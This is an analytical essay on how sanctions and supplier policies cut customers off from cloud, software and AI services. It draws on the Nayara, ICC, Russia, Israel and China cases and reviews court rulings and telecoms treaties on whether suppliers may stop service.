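On July 18, 2025, the EU put the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy on its sanctions list. Within ten days, Microsoft had suspended the company's email, Teams messaging and access to data it kept on Microsoft's systems. Nayara's refinery at Vadinar, in Gujarat, has about 8% of India's refining capacity. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara, and a consortium that includes a Russian investment group owns another 49.13%.

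Nayara complained that Microsoft had suspended its services without notice and that Nayara had paid for its licences in full, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*. It also argued that neither US nor Indian law required the suspension. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* reports that Nayara's staff switched to Rediff, an Indian internet company, to keep in touch with each other.

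Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for temporary protection under India's arbitration law, which lets a court preserve the parties' positions while arbitrators handle the dispute. On July 28 the court called on Microsoft to respond, and Microsoft restored the services before the next hearing on July 30. Thyagarajan (2025), in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*, reports that Nayara's lawyers still wanted the application to go ahead. The judge saw no reason to keep it open and let Nayara withdraw it, with the right to return to court if the problem recurred.

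The headline of WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025) overstates the outcome because the court never decided whether Microsoft had broken its contract.

The harm done by the suspension is also hard to measure. Nayara's lawyers told the court that it had caused severe disruption. After Microsoft restored the services, Nayara told WorldECR that there had been "no disruption to business continuity" and that its data was intact. That statement would make a claim for damages harder to support. The refinery did reduce its output that month, but because shipowners wanted to end their contracts and it was running out of places to store fuel, which restoring Microsoft's services could not fix.

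### The International Criminal Court

The United States has never joined the International Criminal Court (ICC), a tribunal in The Hague that tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. The US government objects to the court's investigations of American and Israeli conduct. On February 6, 2025, President Trump signed an order imposing sanctions on the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan.

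In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. According to *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that nothing the company had done amounted to a "cessation of services" to the court.

Both statements can be true, because one official can lose an email account while the court keeps its contract. Microsoft said at the time that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that disconnected the official, but it did not make clear which of them had switched off the account. Weeks earlier, the company had promised to contest any order to suspend its European cloud services, but sanctions on one person did not test that promise.

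The US government later sanctioned more of the court's judges and prosecutors. OFAC's *General License No. 9* (2025) gave suppliers 30 days, until September 19, to wind down their dealings with people listed on August 20, 2025. OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026) gave them until September 17 for people listed on August 18, 2026. These licences protect a supplier that takes time to close an account, but do not require it to give the customer that time.

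Nicolas Guillou, a French judge on the list, said in EenVandaag's *Internationaal Strafhof staat onder zware Amerikaanse druk, maar zet door* (2026) that the American company Expedia cancelled his reservation at a hotel in France 12 hours after he made it. Expedia was complying with US law, which bars it from serving him anywhere.

The court as an institution had more warning, and in the first months after the February order its staff backed up evidence in case Microsoft withdrew. In October 2025 a Microsoft spokesperson said the company was convinced that nothing impeded its ability to keep serving the court. That month the court confirmed it was replacing Microsoft Office with openDesk, a set of office programs from a German public company. Because openDesk is open source, the court can run it on its own machines or change hosts without the developer's permission.

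By September 2026 the International Criminal Court had stopped using Microsoft's software and had paid its staff months in advance, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Azernews' *Microsoft ends cooperation with ICC* (2026) reported instead that Microsoft had ended the relationship. That account came from a single defence lawyer through the Russian state news agency TASS, whereas the Financial Times had interviewed the court's deputy prosecutor.

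Office software was probably easier to replace than the court's evidence systems. In 2022 the prosecutor's office had signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract for RelativityOne, an American cloud system for storing and analysing evidence, and it also kept evidence in eVault, another American product. CNews' *Больше никакой Америки. Международный уголовный суд полностью отказывается от ИТ-сервисов из США* (September 2026) reported that the court had decided to abandon every system from companies under US jurisdiction. openDesk handles email and documents, so the court would need something else to search its evidence.

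On October 9, 2026, the US government sanctioned the whole court. Quell (2026) reported in *‘Piece by piece’* that the sanctions would cut the court off from US technology companies and banks, and that Americans had six months to end their business with it.

The Treasury made an exception for software on the same day. Mr. Sanctions' *October 9, 2026* (2026) reproduces the title of General License 14, which authorises "certain transactions related to telecommunications and enterprise software" involving the court. Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a Dutch newspaper report, says the licence lets American companies supply, develop and maintain such software and has no end date.

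The court may therefore be able to keep its remaining American software after the general six-month period ends in April 2027, for as long as OFAC leaves the licence in place. Paying for the software could be harder, because ABN AMRO, the Dutch bank that handles the court's salaries, might close the court's accounts, EenVandaag reports. The licence reportedly covers some transactions through the court's blocked accounts, but a bank can still refuse to handle them.

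The International Criminal Court's best legal remedy is against the US government. Three of its judges are suing to overturn the sanctions against them and the presidential order that authorized them, according to MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*. The government used the same order to sanction the court, so a ruling against the order could also help the court.

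### Cloud providers in Russia after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, most large Western cloud providers began by turning away new Russian customers. Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia on March 4. Amazon's AWS stopped accepting new accounts from Russia and Belarus a few days later, and Google Cloud stopped taking new Russian customers. Existing customers of all three could generally keep their service, although payment became difficult after Visa and Mastercard left Russia and sanctions hit the main Russian banks. Some internet carriers also cut their Russian connections.

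Two makers of business software went further. Oracle suspended its operations in Russia in early March, and SAP, a German company, announced that month that it would shut down its cloud there. SAP offered customers not under sanctions the choice of having their data deleted, returned to them or moved to a data centre abroad. Those that moved would keep the service only until their subscriptions ran out. These terms were better than most customers get when a supplier leaves a country, because they let customers recover their data and gave them some time to rebuild.

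Sanctions were extended to the remaining cloud services nearly two years later, in December 2023, when the EU banned the supply of business-management and industrial-design software to the Russian government and companies established in Russia. Suppliers had until March 20, 2024 to wind down existing contracts. Microsoft then told Russian business customers that they would lose more than 50 products, including parts of its Azure cloud and the Power BI data-analysis program. Softline, a Russian reseller, announced that the cutoff had been postponed to the end of March. The United States adopted a similar ban in June 2024 and gave suppliers until September to comply.

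Russian customers who stayed with these providers in 2022 therefore got about two more years of service. That was long enough for an organised company to move, but customers couldn't have known in advance how long they would have. In October 2025 the EU extended its service bans to AI services and high-performance computing.

### Suppliers that acted on their own rules

On September 25, 2025, Microsoft said it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, though no law required it to. In August, The Guardian and two partner publications had reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company examined its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and found evidence supporting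 parts of the report.

Microsoft kept serving the rest of the ministry and said the decision did not affect its cybersecurity work for Israel. The unit seems to have lost little data, since the August story appeared seven weeks before the suspension and The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings within days of it. Israel's Project Nimbus contract with Google and Amazon reportedly restricts such suspensions.

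OpenAI had never offered its services in China, but developers there had reached its models by disguising their location or going through intermediaries. In June 2024, OpenAI emailed some of them to say it would block traffic from unsupported places starting July 9, which gave them about two weeks' notice. Chinese competitors quickly offered free usage and help with switching.

Microsoft continued to sell OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese businesses through Azure, from data centres outside China. An eligible company in Shanghai could therefore use a model through Microsoft that OpenAI would not supply directly. OpenAI broke no promise to the Chinese users it cut off, but those whose products depended on its models still had to find a replacement.

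On September 5, 2025, Anthropic extended its restrictions from where customers are located to who owns them. It barred any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places where it does not sell, such as China. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore became ineligible, even though Singapore was a supported country. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data, and that they might use its models to help train competing models.

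The US government had applied a similar headquarters test to chip exports since 2023, but it had not required one for hosted models. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the new rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

An ownership rule can cut off a customer that has not changed how it uses the service. A software firm in Jakarta that sold 60% of its shares to a Chinese investor would lose access to Claude when the sale closed. It could also lose access if a Chinese company bought one of its existing owners.

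Suppliers have since become better at finding such users. Leiphone's *独家丨AWS、微软中国迎来「Claude封号潮」* described a wave of bans on Claude accounts at AWS and Microsoft in China in September 2026. Some of the accounts were registered in Singapore but were exposed on a Sunday that China had made a working day to make up for its Mid-Autumn holiday, presumably because they were unusually busy for a weekend in Singapore. A Singapore business working to a Sunday deadline could show a similar pattern.

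### Answers to the five questions

| Case | Notice | Existing service | Who decided | Restoration | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nayara, July 2025 | None, according to Nayara | Stopped, including access to data | Microsoft, citing EU sanctions | Within days, before any ruling | None announced |
| ICC prosecutor's email, 2025 | Unclear | One account stopped; the court's service continued | The US government set the rule; who closed the account is unclear | None reported | None reported |
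| ICC officials listed in August 2025 and August 2026 | Suppliers had 30 days to wind down, but could stop sooner | US companies had to stop | US government | None while the sanctions last | None reported |
| ICC as a whole, October 2026 | Six months | A licence with no end date covers some software | US government | Not applicable to licensed software | None announced |
| Existing cloud customers in Russia, 2022–2024 | About three months under the EU's software ban | Many kept service for two years | Suppliers at first, then the EU and US | None | No general scheme |
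| Israeli military unit, September 2025 | No public notice, but seven weeks after the press report | Some storage and AI services stopped | Microsoft | None announced | None announced |
| OpenAI users in China, June 2024 | About two weeks | Stopped, though Azure remained open to some businesses | OpenAI | None | None announced |
| Companies with Chinese owners, September 2025 | None | Lost eligibility at once | Anthropic | None | None announced |
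| Claude accounts in China, September 2026 | None reported | Stopped for identified accounts | The suppliers | None reported | None reported |

Governments gave the longest notice periods, which they wrote into the sanctions. Suppliers acting on their own judgement gave two weeks or less, and often no notice. A supplier that suspects a breach has a reason to act quickly, because a customer can use a month's notice to hide its ownership or copy the model's answers. Acting quickly also denies honest customers that notice.

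### Why suppliers stop more than the law requires

Suppliers sometimes cut off customers whom they could legally go on serving. Lawyers call this over-compliance. It happens because the penalty for breaking sanctions is far larger than the profit from one customer. Roughly, a cautious supplier will stop when

**chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > profit from the customer + cost of breaking the contract**

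Suppose a customer brings in $1 million of profit, but serving it could expose the supplier to a $40 million penalty. If breaking the contract costs nothing, the supplier gains by cutting the customer off once it puts the chance of the penalty above 2.5%. If the supplier would owe $3 million in damages for breaking the contract, that threshold rises to 10%. Standard cloud contracts usually cap the supplier's liability and allow suspensions for legal reasons, so the real threshold is often close to 2.5%.

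Small customers are especially at risk of losing access. A legal opinion on an unusual ownership structure might cost more than a small account earns in a year, so the supplier may close the account without finding out whether the law requires it. Compliance managers also have personal reasons to be cautious, because breaking the US sanctions on ICC officials can bring up to 20 years in prison and they get no share of the profit from keeping a doubtful customer.

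Nayara mostly fits this pattern. The company was right that US and Indian law did not require the suspension, but the question was whether EU law did. EU sanctions bind European companies and anyone else doing business at least partly in the EU. EU law would normally not have applied if Microsoft's Indian subsidiary served Nayara entirely from India, but it might have if the contract, support staff or servers involved Microsoft's large operations in Ireland. Microsoft has not said publicly which was the case.

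The possible penalties help explain why Microsoft did not wait to be sure. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to set maximum fines for the most serious sanctions breaches at no less than 5% of a company's worldwide turnover or €40 million. For Microsoft, 5% would have been about $14 billion. A court was unlikely to impose a fine near that size over one refinery's email, but even a small chance of a much lower fine could outweigh what Nayara paid Microsoft.

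Microsoft then restored every service while Nayara was still on the EU list, which suggests that the complete suspension had gone further than the law required. Alternatively, the EU may have given Microsoft some private assurance, since Microsoft said it was in talks with the EU about keeping the service going. Or Microsoft may have decided that a fight in an Indian court would be worse than the remaining legal risk in Europe. It restored the services two days after the court called on it to respond, which fits this last explanation but does not prove that the lawsuit caused the restoration.

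A smaller Dutch case is clearer. In September 2026, CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026) reported that ProcoliX, a provider of cloud services and secure email, had given up its contracts with the ICC for fear of US sanctions. The United States had by then sanctioned individual officials but not the court itself, so even an American company could still have served it. Three weeks later Washington did sanction the court, so a withdrawal that may have looked over-cautious at first came to look prudent. The case also suggests that choosing a local supplier may not protect a customer from US sanctions, because the supplier may fear them just as much.

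In Russia, by contrast, Microsoft, Amazon and Google kept serving existing customers while the law allowed it, despite heavy public pressure to leave. One possible reason is that they had thousands of similar customers there, which made it worthwhile to work out exactly what the sanctions permitted.

A government can reduce over-compliance by making the legal position clear. In October 2019, Adobe told customers in Venezuela that a US order required it to close all their accounts on October 28 and prevented it from paying refunds. It soon agreed to refund customers who had bought directly from it. After the US government granted it a licence, Adobe announced that it would stay in Venezuela. The ICC's software licence might reassure suppliers in the same way. Dutch ministers told parliament in December 2025 that they were also talking to the court's service providers to prevent over-compliance.

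Another option is to penalize suppliers for withdrawing. The EU's blocking statute can forbid European companies to obey particular foreign sanctions, and Quell reports that the Dutch foreign minister called using it for the ICC the "nuclear option". A company such as ProcoliX would then face penalties whether or not it obeyed the sanctions. The court's registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, does not blame banks and insurers for being careful. He told EenVandaag that carrying geopolitical risk is not their job, and that the states that founded the court should make sure it can function.

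### Which cut-offs become public

These cases are not a representative sample of cloud contracts. Nayara could afford senior lawyers and could cite its role in the national energy supply. The ICC is famous, and Microsoft's Israeli customer became news because journalists had spent months investigating it. A clinic in Tehran or a ten-person company in Singapore that loses its account can usually complain only to the supplier's help desk.

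Relying on cases that made the news makes cut-offs look more common than they are. It may also make restoration look more likely than it is, because the customers in these cases are the ones best able to sue or to enlist a government. Nayara got its services back in days, but a smaller company might have waited much longer or moved to another provider.

Refusals are even harder to see. If a supplier reviews a customer's ownership papers and declines to sign, the customer has no service, but the supplier has broken no contract and there is nothing to restore. Microsoft, Google and Amazon already publish regular counts of governments' requests for their customers' data. If they also published how many accounts they close or refuse because of sanctions, along with how many they serve, a buyer could make a first estimate of its own risk.

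## Court rulings on suppliers who stop because a foreign law forbids supply

A supplier that cuts off a foreign customer on its own government's orders may still have broken its contract. If the customer sues outside the supplier's country, the court must decide whether the order excuses the supplier. In the best-known rulings since 1982, courts have often refused to treat a foreign ban as an excuse unless the contract allowed for one. But most of these cases concerned money or ordinary goods, which a local subsidiary could hand over without its parent's help, whereas a local cloud subsidiary often depends on its parent to keep the service running.

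### Governing law, place of performance and the contracting company

A contract's governing law is the national law that decides what the contract means and whether someone has broken it. Companies usually choose it in writing. If Indian law governs a contract, a German or American ban is foreign law, and the supplier has to give an Indian court a reason to take it into account.

One such reason can be that the contract must be performed in the country whose law forbids it. In *Ralli Bros* (1920), a contract under English law required shippers to pay freight in Barcelona, where Spanish law had capped the price. The English Court of Appeal refused to make them pay more than the cap, because doing so would have been illegal in Spain, where payment was due. Under a similar EU rule, a court may give effect to certain mandatory laws of the country where a contract is to be performed if those laws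 make performance unlawful. The court may consider a ban from any other country only as a fact, for example when deciding whether the supplier could realistically have delivered.

Which company signed the contract also matters. A subsidiary is legally separate from its parent, so a ban that binds the parent may not bind the subsidiary. The separation can also hurt the customer, because it can normally enforce a judgment only against the company it sued.

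### A Dutch subsidiary and the Soviet pipeline

*Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982) arose from President Reagan's Soviet pipeline controls. A French company had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, ground sensors used to search for oil, for delivery to the Soviet Union, according to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*. Sensor, the Dutch seller, had an American parent and refused to deliver because the controls covered American companies' foreign subsidiaries.

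The contract did not name a governing law, so the District Court in The Hague applied the law of the seller's country, the Netherlands. It then considered whether international law allowed the United States to regulate the sale, and rejected each possible basis:

- Sensor was not American just because Americans owned it. A 1956 treaty between the two countries treated a company as belonging to the country under whose law it was formed.
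- A state may regulate some conduct abroad that threatens its security, but the court did not think that this covered the foreign-policy aims of the embargo.
- The sale would not have direct and unlawful effects inside the United States.

On September 17, 1982, the court ordered Sensor to deliver and set a penalty for each day of delay.

The ruling favours a customer that contracts with a company formed in its own region, under that region's law. It gives weaker support to a buyer of AI chips. The court in The Hague rejected a claim of authority based mainly on who owned the seller, whereas the US now claims authority over advanced chips because of the American technology used to make them. The decision also came from a lower court in urgent proceedings, so judges elsewhere can ignore it.

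### Libyan money in London

On January 8, 1986, President Reagan froze Libyan government property held by Americans and their overseas branches. The Libyan Arab Foreign Bank had accounts in New York and London with Bankers Trust, a New York bank. According to Quimbee's *Libyan Arab Foreign Bank v. Bankers Trust Co*, the New York office had been due to move about $165 million to London the day before the freeze. The Libyan bank sued in England for almost $300 million that was, or should have been, in its London account.

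Bankers Trust argued that banks normally settle large dollar payments through New York, where paying the Libyan bank would have been a crime. Mr Justice Staughton ruled against Bankers Trust in September 1987. English law governed the account because it was kept in London. The Libyan bank was entitled to demand its money there in cash, so Bankers Trust could pay without doing anything illegal in New York. *Freezing Foreign Bank Accounts*, a journal note on the case, describes the decisive role of cash as surprising.

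The judge also distinguished performing a contract from preparing to perform it. Bankers Trust had to pay in London even if obtaining the banknotes required it to do something unlawful in New York. The US Treasury then licensed the payment. According to Ellinger's *Banks and Extra-Territorial Orders*, another English judge in effect followed the decision in a second case about frozen Libyan money, against Manufacturers Hanover.

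A cloud customer could use the same distinction between performance and preparation. If the contract requires the supplier to provide computing power from servers in London, running those servers is performance, and downloading an update from Seattle is arguably only preparation. The customer has a stronger case if the contract names the country the service will come from and does not make any American step part of the service. But Bankers Trust could have paid in sterling, which was plentiful in London, whereas a supplier has no equivalent substitute for a particular AI model.

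### The EU blocking statute and Bank Melli

The EU's blocking statute, a 1996 regulation, forbids EU companies to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex, which are American measures against Cuba and Iran. A company may ask the European Commission for permission to comply if not complying would seriously harm it. It may also sue to recover losses caused by the listed laws. Member states set the penalties for breaking the statute.

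Bank Melli, an Iranian state-owned bank with a branch in Germany, relied on Telekom Deutschland for its phone and internet connections. In November 2018, after the United States renewed its sanctions on Iran, Telekom ended the contracts without giving a reason, and the bank sued in Germany. Telekom's parent, Deutsche Telekom, made about half its turnover in the United States (Reuters, *EU firms can scrap Iran deals if U.S. sanctions' costs too high*, 2021).

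The appeal court in Hamburg doubted that the statute adequately protected companies like Telekom. Lupicinio's *Judgment of the Court of Justice on Case C-124/20, Bank Melli Iran* explains that the Commission gave permission sparingly and that a risk of financial loss alone was not enough. The Hamburg court therefore asked the EU's highest court how far Telekom's duty went.

In December 2021, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021) that a customer can rely on the EU blocking statute in a civil lawsuit. The court also held that the statute's ban on complying with certain US sanctions applies even when no American authority has sent the supplier an order, so it covers a supplier that withdraws as a precaution.

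Under the statute, an EU supplier may still end a contract without giving a reason, if the contract and national law permit it. But if the customer produces evidence suggesting that the supplier was complying with a listed law, the supplier must prove that it had another reason. If it cannot, a court may declare the termination void, so the customer keeps the service instead of only receiving compensation. The supplier can avoid that result only by showing that continuing would cause it disproportionate economic loss. The court weighs that loss against the statute's purpose of protecting the EU from foreign interference, and considers whether the supplier asked the Commission for permission to comply.

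Advocate General Hogan (2021), in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH*, had advised the court to interpret the duty more strictly, so that a supplier ending such a contract would have to justify itself from the start. The law firm Steptoe's *First Court of Justice judgment to interpret EU Blocking Statute* notes that the court did not repeat some of his more far-reaching statements. It left the Hamburg court to decide whether the possible loss to Telekom was disproportionate.

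A customer should therefore have its contract require the supplier to state the reason for any termination in writing. A letter mentioning American sanctions would be strong evidence that the supplier stopped because of them, and a false reason might be easy to disprove. The test protects customers of large international suppliers less, because a supplier that does more business in the United States can more easily show a disproportionate loss.

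### English rulings on what a clause excuses

The wording of a contract can matter more than any rule about foreign law. English law governs many international contracts, and English courts generally hold companies to the terms they signed.

*Lamesa v. Cynergy* (2020) concerned a £30 million loan from a Cypriot company to Cynergy, a British bank. In April 2018 the United States sanctioned the Russian businessman who ultimately owned the lender, and Cynergy stopped paying interest. American law did not directly forbid a British bank to pay, but secondary sanctions could have cut Cynergy off from the US financial system. The loan agreement excused non-payment "in order to comply with any mandatory provision of law".

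The lender argued that a threat of punishment by a foreign government was not a mandatory provision that Cynergy had to obey. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Both sides had known of the risk of American sanctions when they signed, and the clause was wide enough to cover them. Cynergy still owed the interest, but did not have to pay it while the risk lasted.

Cloud customers often accept similar wording without noticing. A clause that excuses a supplier for obeying "applicable law" leaves room to argue about whose law applies, while one that covers "any law, including sanctions of any country" leaves almost none. A customer that wants protection should limit the excuse to laws of named countries that directly prohibit the supplier that signed the contract from providing the service.

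In *MUR Shipping v. RTI* (2024), the supplier had an obvious way to continue despite sanctions. MUR, a Dutch shipowner, had agreed to carry bauxite from Guinea to Ukraine for RTI, which was to pay in dollars. In April 2018 the United States sanctioned RTI's parent company, which made dollar payments difficult, and MUR suspended the shipments. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover any conversion costs.

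The contract's force majeure clause did not cover problems that MUR could overcome by "reasonable endeavours". Arbitrators decided that MUR should have accepted the euros, but the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that it did not have to. Reasonable endeavours meant trying to perform the contract as written, and the contract required payment in dollars. Neither side had to accept something different unless the contract clearly said so.

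Under a similar clause, a supplier forbidden to provide one AI model would probably not have to offer another, even if the customer would accept it. The supplier also could not insist that the customer accept a weaker model as full performance. A customer that wants a right to a substitute should have the contract specify the acceptable models or data centres and the price.

In *Celestial Aviation v. UniCredit* (2024), the ban came from Britain, where the bank had to pay. Irish companies had leased aircraft to Russian airlines and held letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay on demand if they receive the right documents. UniCredit's London branch had guaranteed payment. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the leasing companies demanded payment, and UniCredit refused because of new British sanctions.

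The leasing companies pointed out that paying them would not give Russia any aircraft, since the planes were already there and the companies wanted them back. The Court of Appeal held that the British ban still covered the payments. The ban applied to money provided "in connection with" an arrangement for supplying aircraft, and the letters of credit were connected with the leases, even though both were older than the sanctions. UniCredit therefore needed a licence to pay. By the time it obtained one and paid, the main dispute was over interest and costs.

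Even a well-drafted contract cannot override a ban in the country where performance takes place, but it can require the supplier to apply for a licence within a few days, keep the customer informed and pay for any avoidable delay. Existing contracts need these terms too, because a broadly written ban can cover arrangements that were lawful when they began.

### SAP and Nayara Energy

The recent ruling on facts closest to a cloud cut-off comes from India, in Nayara Energy's dispute with its software supplier SAP. Nayara's case against Microsoft, another supplier, ended without a decision on the contract. Nayara had SAP's software installed but relied on SAP for updates, security patches, licence keys and experts. On July 24, 2025, six days after the EU sanctioned Nayara, SAP's Indian subsidiary emailed to say it could no longer provide support.

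Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court that September. India had just changed its sales tax, and Nayara's lawyers said the company could not issue invoices without a software patch, according to Bar and Bench's *Delhi High Court denies urgent relief to Nayara in suit against SAP*. SAP India replied that it had not released such a patch to anyone.

The parties mainly disputed who provided the service and under which law. Nayara argued that the contract was between two Indian companies, under Indian law, for services in India. SAP India answered that its staff could not provide the support without its parent company in Germany. The contract described the support as coming from employees across the SAP group. Under another clause, the group accepted no liability if export laws, including those of the EU and Germany, forced it to limit or end access.

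Since February 2025, EU law has also required EU companies to make their "best efforts" to stop subsidiaries abroad from undermining these sanctions. SAP India's lawyer said that the company's officials could go to prison in Germany if it resumed the service.

On September 23, 2025, in *Nayara Energy Limited vs Sap India Private Limited & Anr*, Justice Bansal declined to order SAP to restore supply immediately and asked it to reply in writing. Bar and Bench reported that he told Nayara's lawyers, referring to SAP's side, that things were "not in his control".

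A year later, on September 21, 2026, another judge, Justice Vikas Mahajan, ordered SAP India to restore all the support Nayara had received before the cut-off. Business Standard's *SAP must restore Nayara Energy services* (2026) reports that he relied on a term giving Indian law priority if it conflicted with foreign rules. He described the EU sanctions as "unproven" at that stage and treated SAP India as separate from its German parent. He also gave weight to Nayara's role in India's energy supply during an oil crisis.

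Jha's *EU sanctions cannot override contracts* reported that SAP had to restore support immediately and that the judge refused its request to delay the ruling for a few weeks. On November 18, the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala reported an order for the support to continue despite the sanctions.

Nayara's victory is provisional, because the judge found only that SAP had probably broken the contract. He has not yet had to decide what happens if SAP India needs a patch that German law forbids its parent to send. Nayara also waited nearly 14 months, and it survived because the installed software kept working. A company using a hosted service could not have expected that.

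The priority given to Indian law seems to have protected Nayara from a clause that otherwise favoured SAP. A customer should try to obtain a similar priority term and make clear that it overrides the clauses on export law. Without the priority term, an English court following the approach in *Lamesa* might well have let SAP rely on its detailed exclusion of liability.

### A cloud contract with a US company's Irish subsidiary

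Suppose a Danish hospital group buys cloud services from an American company's Irish subsidiary. Irish law governs the contract, Irish courts hear disputes, and the servers are in Dublin. The US government then orders the parent company to stop supplying foreign hospitals with a particular AI model, and the hospital group loses the service.

The hospitals have a reasonable case that the subsidiary broke the contract. They can cite *Sensor* to argue that the subsidiary is an Irish company, and the Libyan case to argue that it had to perform in Dublin. The supplier will reply that every login and request depends on systems or staff in the United States, so some of the performance was due there. The outcome could depend on the technical description of the service, which lawyers often leave to engineers. If it promises "a global service", the supplier's argument will be stronger.

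The suspension clause is the bigger obstacle. If it covers orders from any government, the hospitals may lose even though Irish law governs the contract. They would then have to argue that the supplier stopped more of the service than the order required, or failed to give the notice the contract required or to apply for a licence.

At present the blocking statute would not help them, because its annex does not list American export controls on AI. The statute does bind an Irish subsidiary, whoever owns it, because the subsidiary was formed in the EU. The Commission could propose adding the export controls to the annex, as it did with the renewed Iran sanctions in 2018. That took about two months, more than three times as long as the suspension of Fable 5 lasted.

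Even a successful claim might recover only part of the loss. In this invented example, the hospitals pay €2.4 million a year in advance and lose the service after three months. Moving to another supplier costs €3 million, and they lose €4 million of income while they do it. The contract excludes lost income and caps damages at one year's fees, not counting refunds. The hospitals would recover:

- if the suspension clause applies but requires a refund: €1.8 million
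- if the supplier broke the contract: €1.8 million + €2.4 million = €4.2 million
- if the contract had no cap or exclusion: €1.8 million + €3 million + €4 million = €8.8 million

A customer who wins damages can probably collect them, because the Irish subsidiary is likely to have bank accounts and buildings in the EU, and courts across the EU enforce one another's judgments. Getting the service back is harder, because Irish and English judges usually prefer awarding damages to ordering a company to run a business under their supervision. Dutch courts are more willing to order performance, as *Sensor* illustrates, so the choice of court affects the remedy as well as the chance of winning.

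An order to restore the service also works only if the subsidiary can obey it. If the parent controls the login software and owns the model, the court could fine the subsidiary every day without bringing the model back. It could more usefully order the subsidiary to hand over the hospitals' data or keep running any part of the service that does not depend on the parent.

The hospitals might also sue the parent if it guaranteed the contract. But American courts are unlikely to order a company to commit a crime under American law. Most US states have laws for enforcing foreign court judgments that award money, but these laws do not cover foreign orders to perform a contract.

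In August 1982, during the pipeline dispute, the French government ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of an American company, to ship compressors for the pipeline despite the US controls. Dresser France shipped them. The US government then barred it from receiving American goods and technology, and it lost access to technical information on its parent's computer in Pittsburgh. French law could force the subsidiary to deliver equipment already in France but had no power to keep the American computer available.

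### Disputes that leave no public judgment

These rulings show which arguments have persuaded judges, but not how often customers who are cut off get compensation or regain service. Most commercial disputes settle, and others end when service returns, as Legion LegalTech's did. Settlements are usually confidential, so later customers cannot learn whether the supplier paid because its contract was weak or because it wanted to avoid publicity.

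Other disputes go to arbitration, where arbitrators chosen by the parties normally decide in private. *MUR* began in arbitration and became public because English law lets a party appeal to a court on a point of law, unless the contract excludes this. The rules of some of the largest arbitration bodies exclude such appeals automatically.

The cases that reach judgment are also unusual. A supplier with a clear excuse rarely gets sued, and one with no excuse has good reason to settle early, so judges mostly see cases where the excuse is doubtful.

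## Precedents from telephone, satellite and internet services

Customers who sue over a lost cloud service may wait more than a year for a ruling. In telecommunications, treaties already set out when one country may cut off another. These treaties protect very little, but telephone and internet traffic has continued between hostile countries for decades, mainly because governments exempted it from their own sanctions.

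### What the telecoms treaties promise

Nearly every government belongs to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms. Its constitution is a binding treaty. Under article 33, members recognise the public's right to use the international service on equal terms. Under article 38, they must maintain the parts of international circuits they control.

The same treaty lets a member stop the service. Under article 34, a member may cut off any private communication that appears dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. Under article 35, it may suspend the international service entirely, or only with certain countries or for certain kinds of traffic, including traffic passing through to other countries. It must notify the other members "immediately" through the ITU's secretary-general, but the notice can come after the suspension has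 begun. It need not notify users or set a date for restoring service. Under article 36, members accept no responsibility towards users, particularly for damages.

Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, members promise access mainly to foreign sellers. A member must let foreign suppliers use its public telephone and data networks on reasonable, non-discriminatory terms for any service it has agreed to open to them. Sixty-nine governments made further commitments on basic telecoms in 1997, and these have had some effect. In 2004 a WTO panel ruled for the United States in a dispute over how much foreign carriers had to pay to connect calls in Mexico, and Mexico agreed to change its rules.

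But a promise to admit foreign sellers does not oblige a country's own companies to serve foreigners. If the US government ordered an American cloud company to stop serving a Kenyan ministry, Kenya would gain little from an American commitment to let Kenyan companies sell in the United States.

The WTO services agreement also has a security exception. In a war or other international emergency, a member may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. In 2019 a panel interpreting the matching exception for goods ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed, then accepted Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian transit traffic. The United States maintains that each country decides for itself whether the exception applies. A government that wins a case may be allowed to retaliate with its own trade restrictions, but users who lost service receive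 no compensation.

### Exemptions written into sanctions

US sanctions law has protected telecoms better than either treaty. Most modern US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which bars presidents from using it to stop any "postal, telegraphic, telephonic, or other personal communication" that transfers nothing of value. Congress later added protection for informational materials. Telephone companies charge for their service, so it is unclear how far the act protects them, but the Treasury has usually resolved this by explicitly authorising telecoms.

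Katkin (2005), in *Communication Breakdown?*, found such exemptions in American sanctions on North Korea, Sudan, Iran and Libya. American companies could carry calls to and from Sudan, for example, but the exemption did not let them supply telecoms equipment or technology to anyone there. A data centre under similar terms could stay connected to the world but be unable to replace its chips as they wore out.

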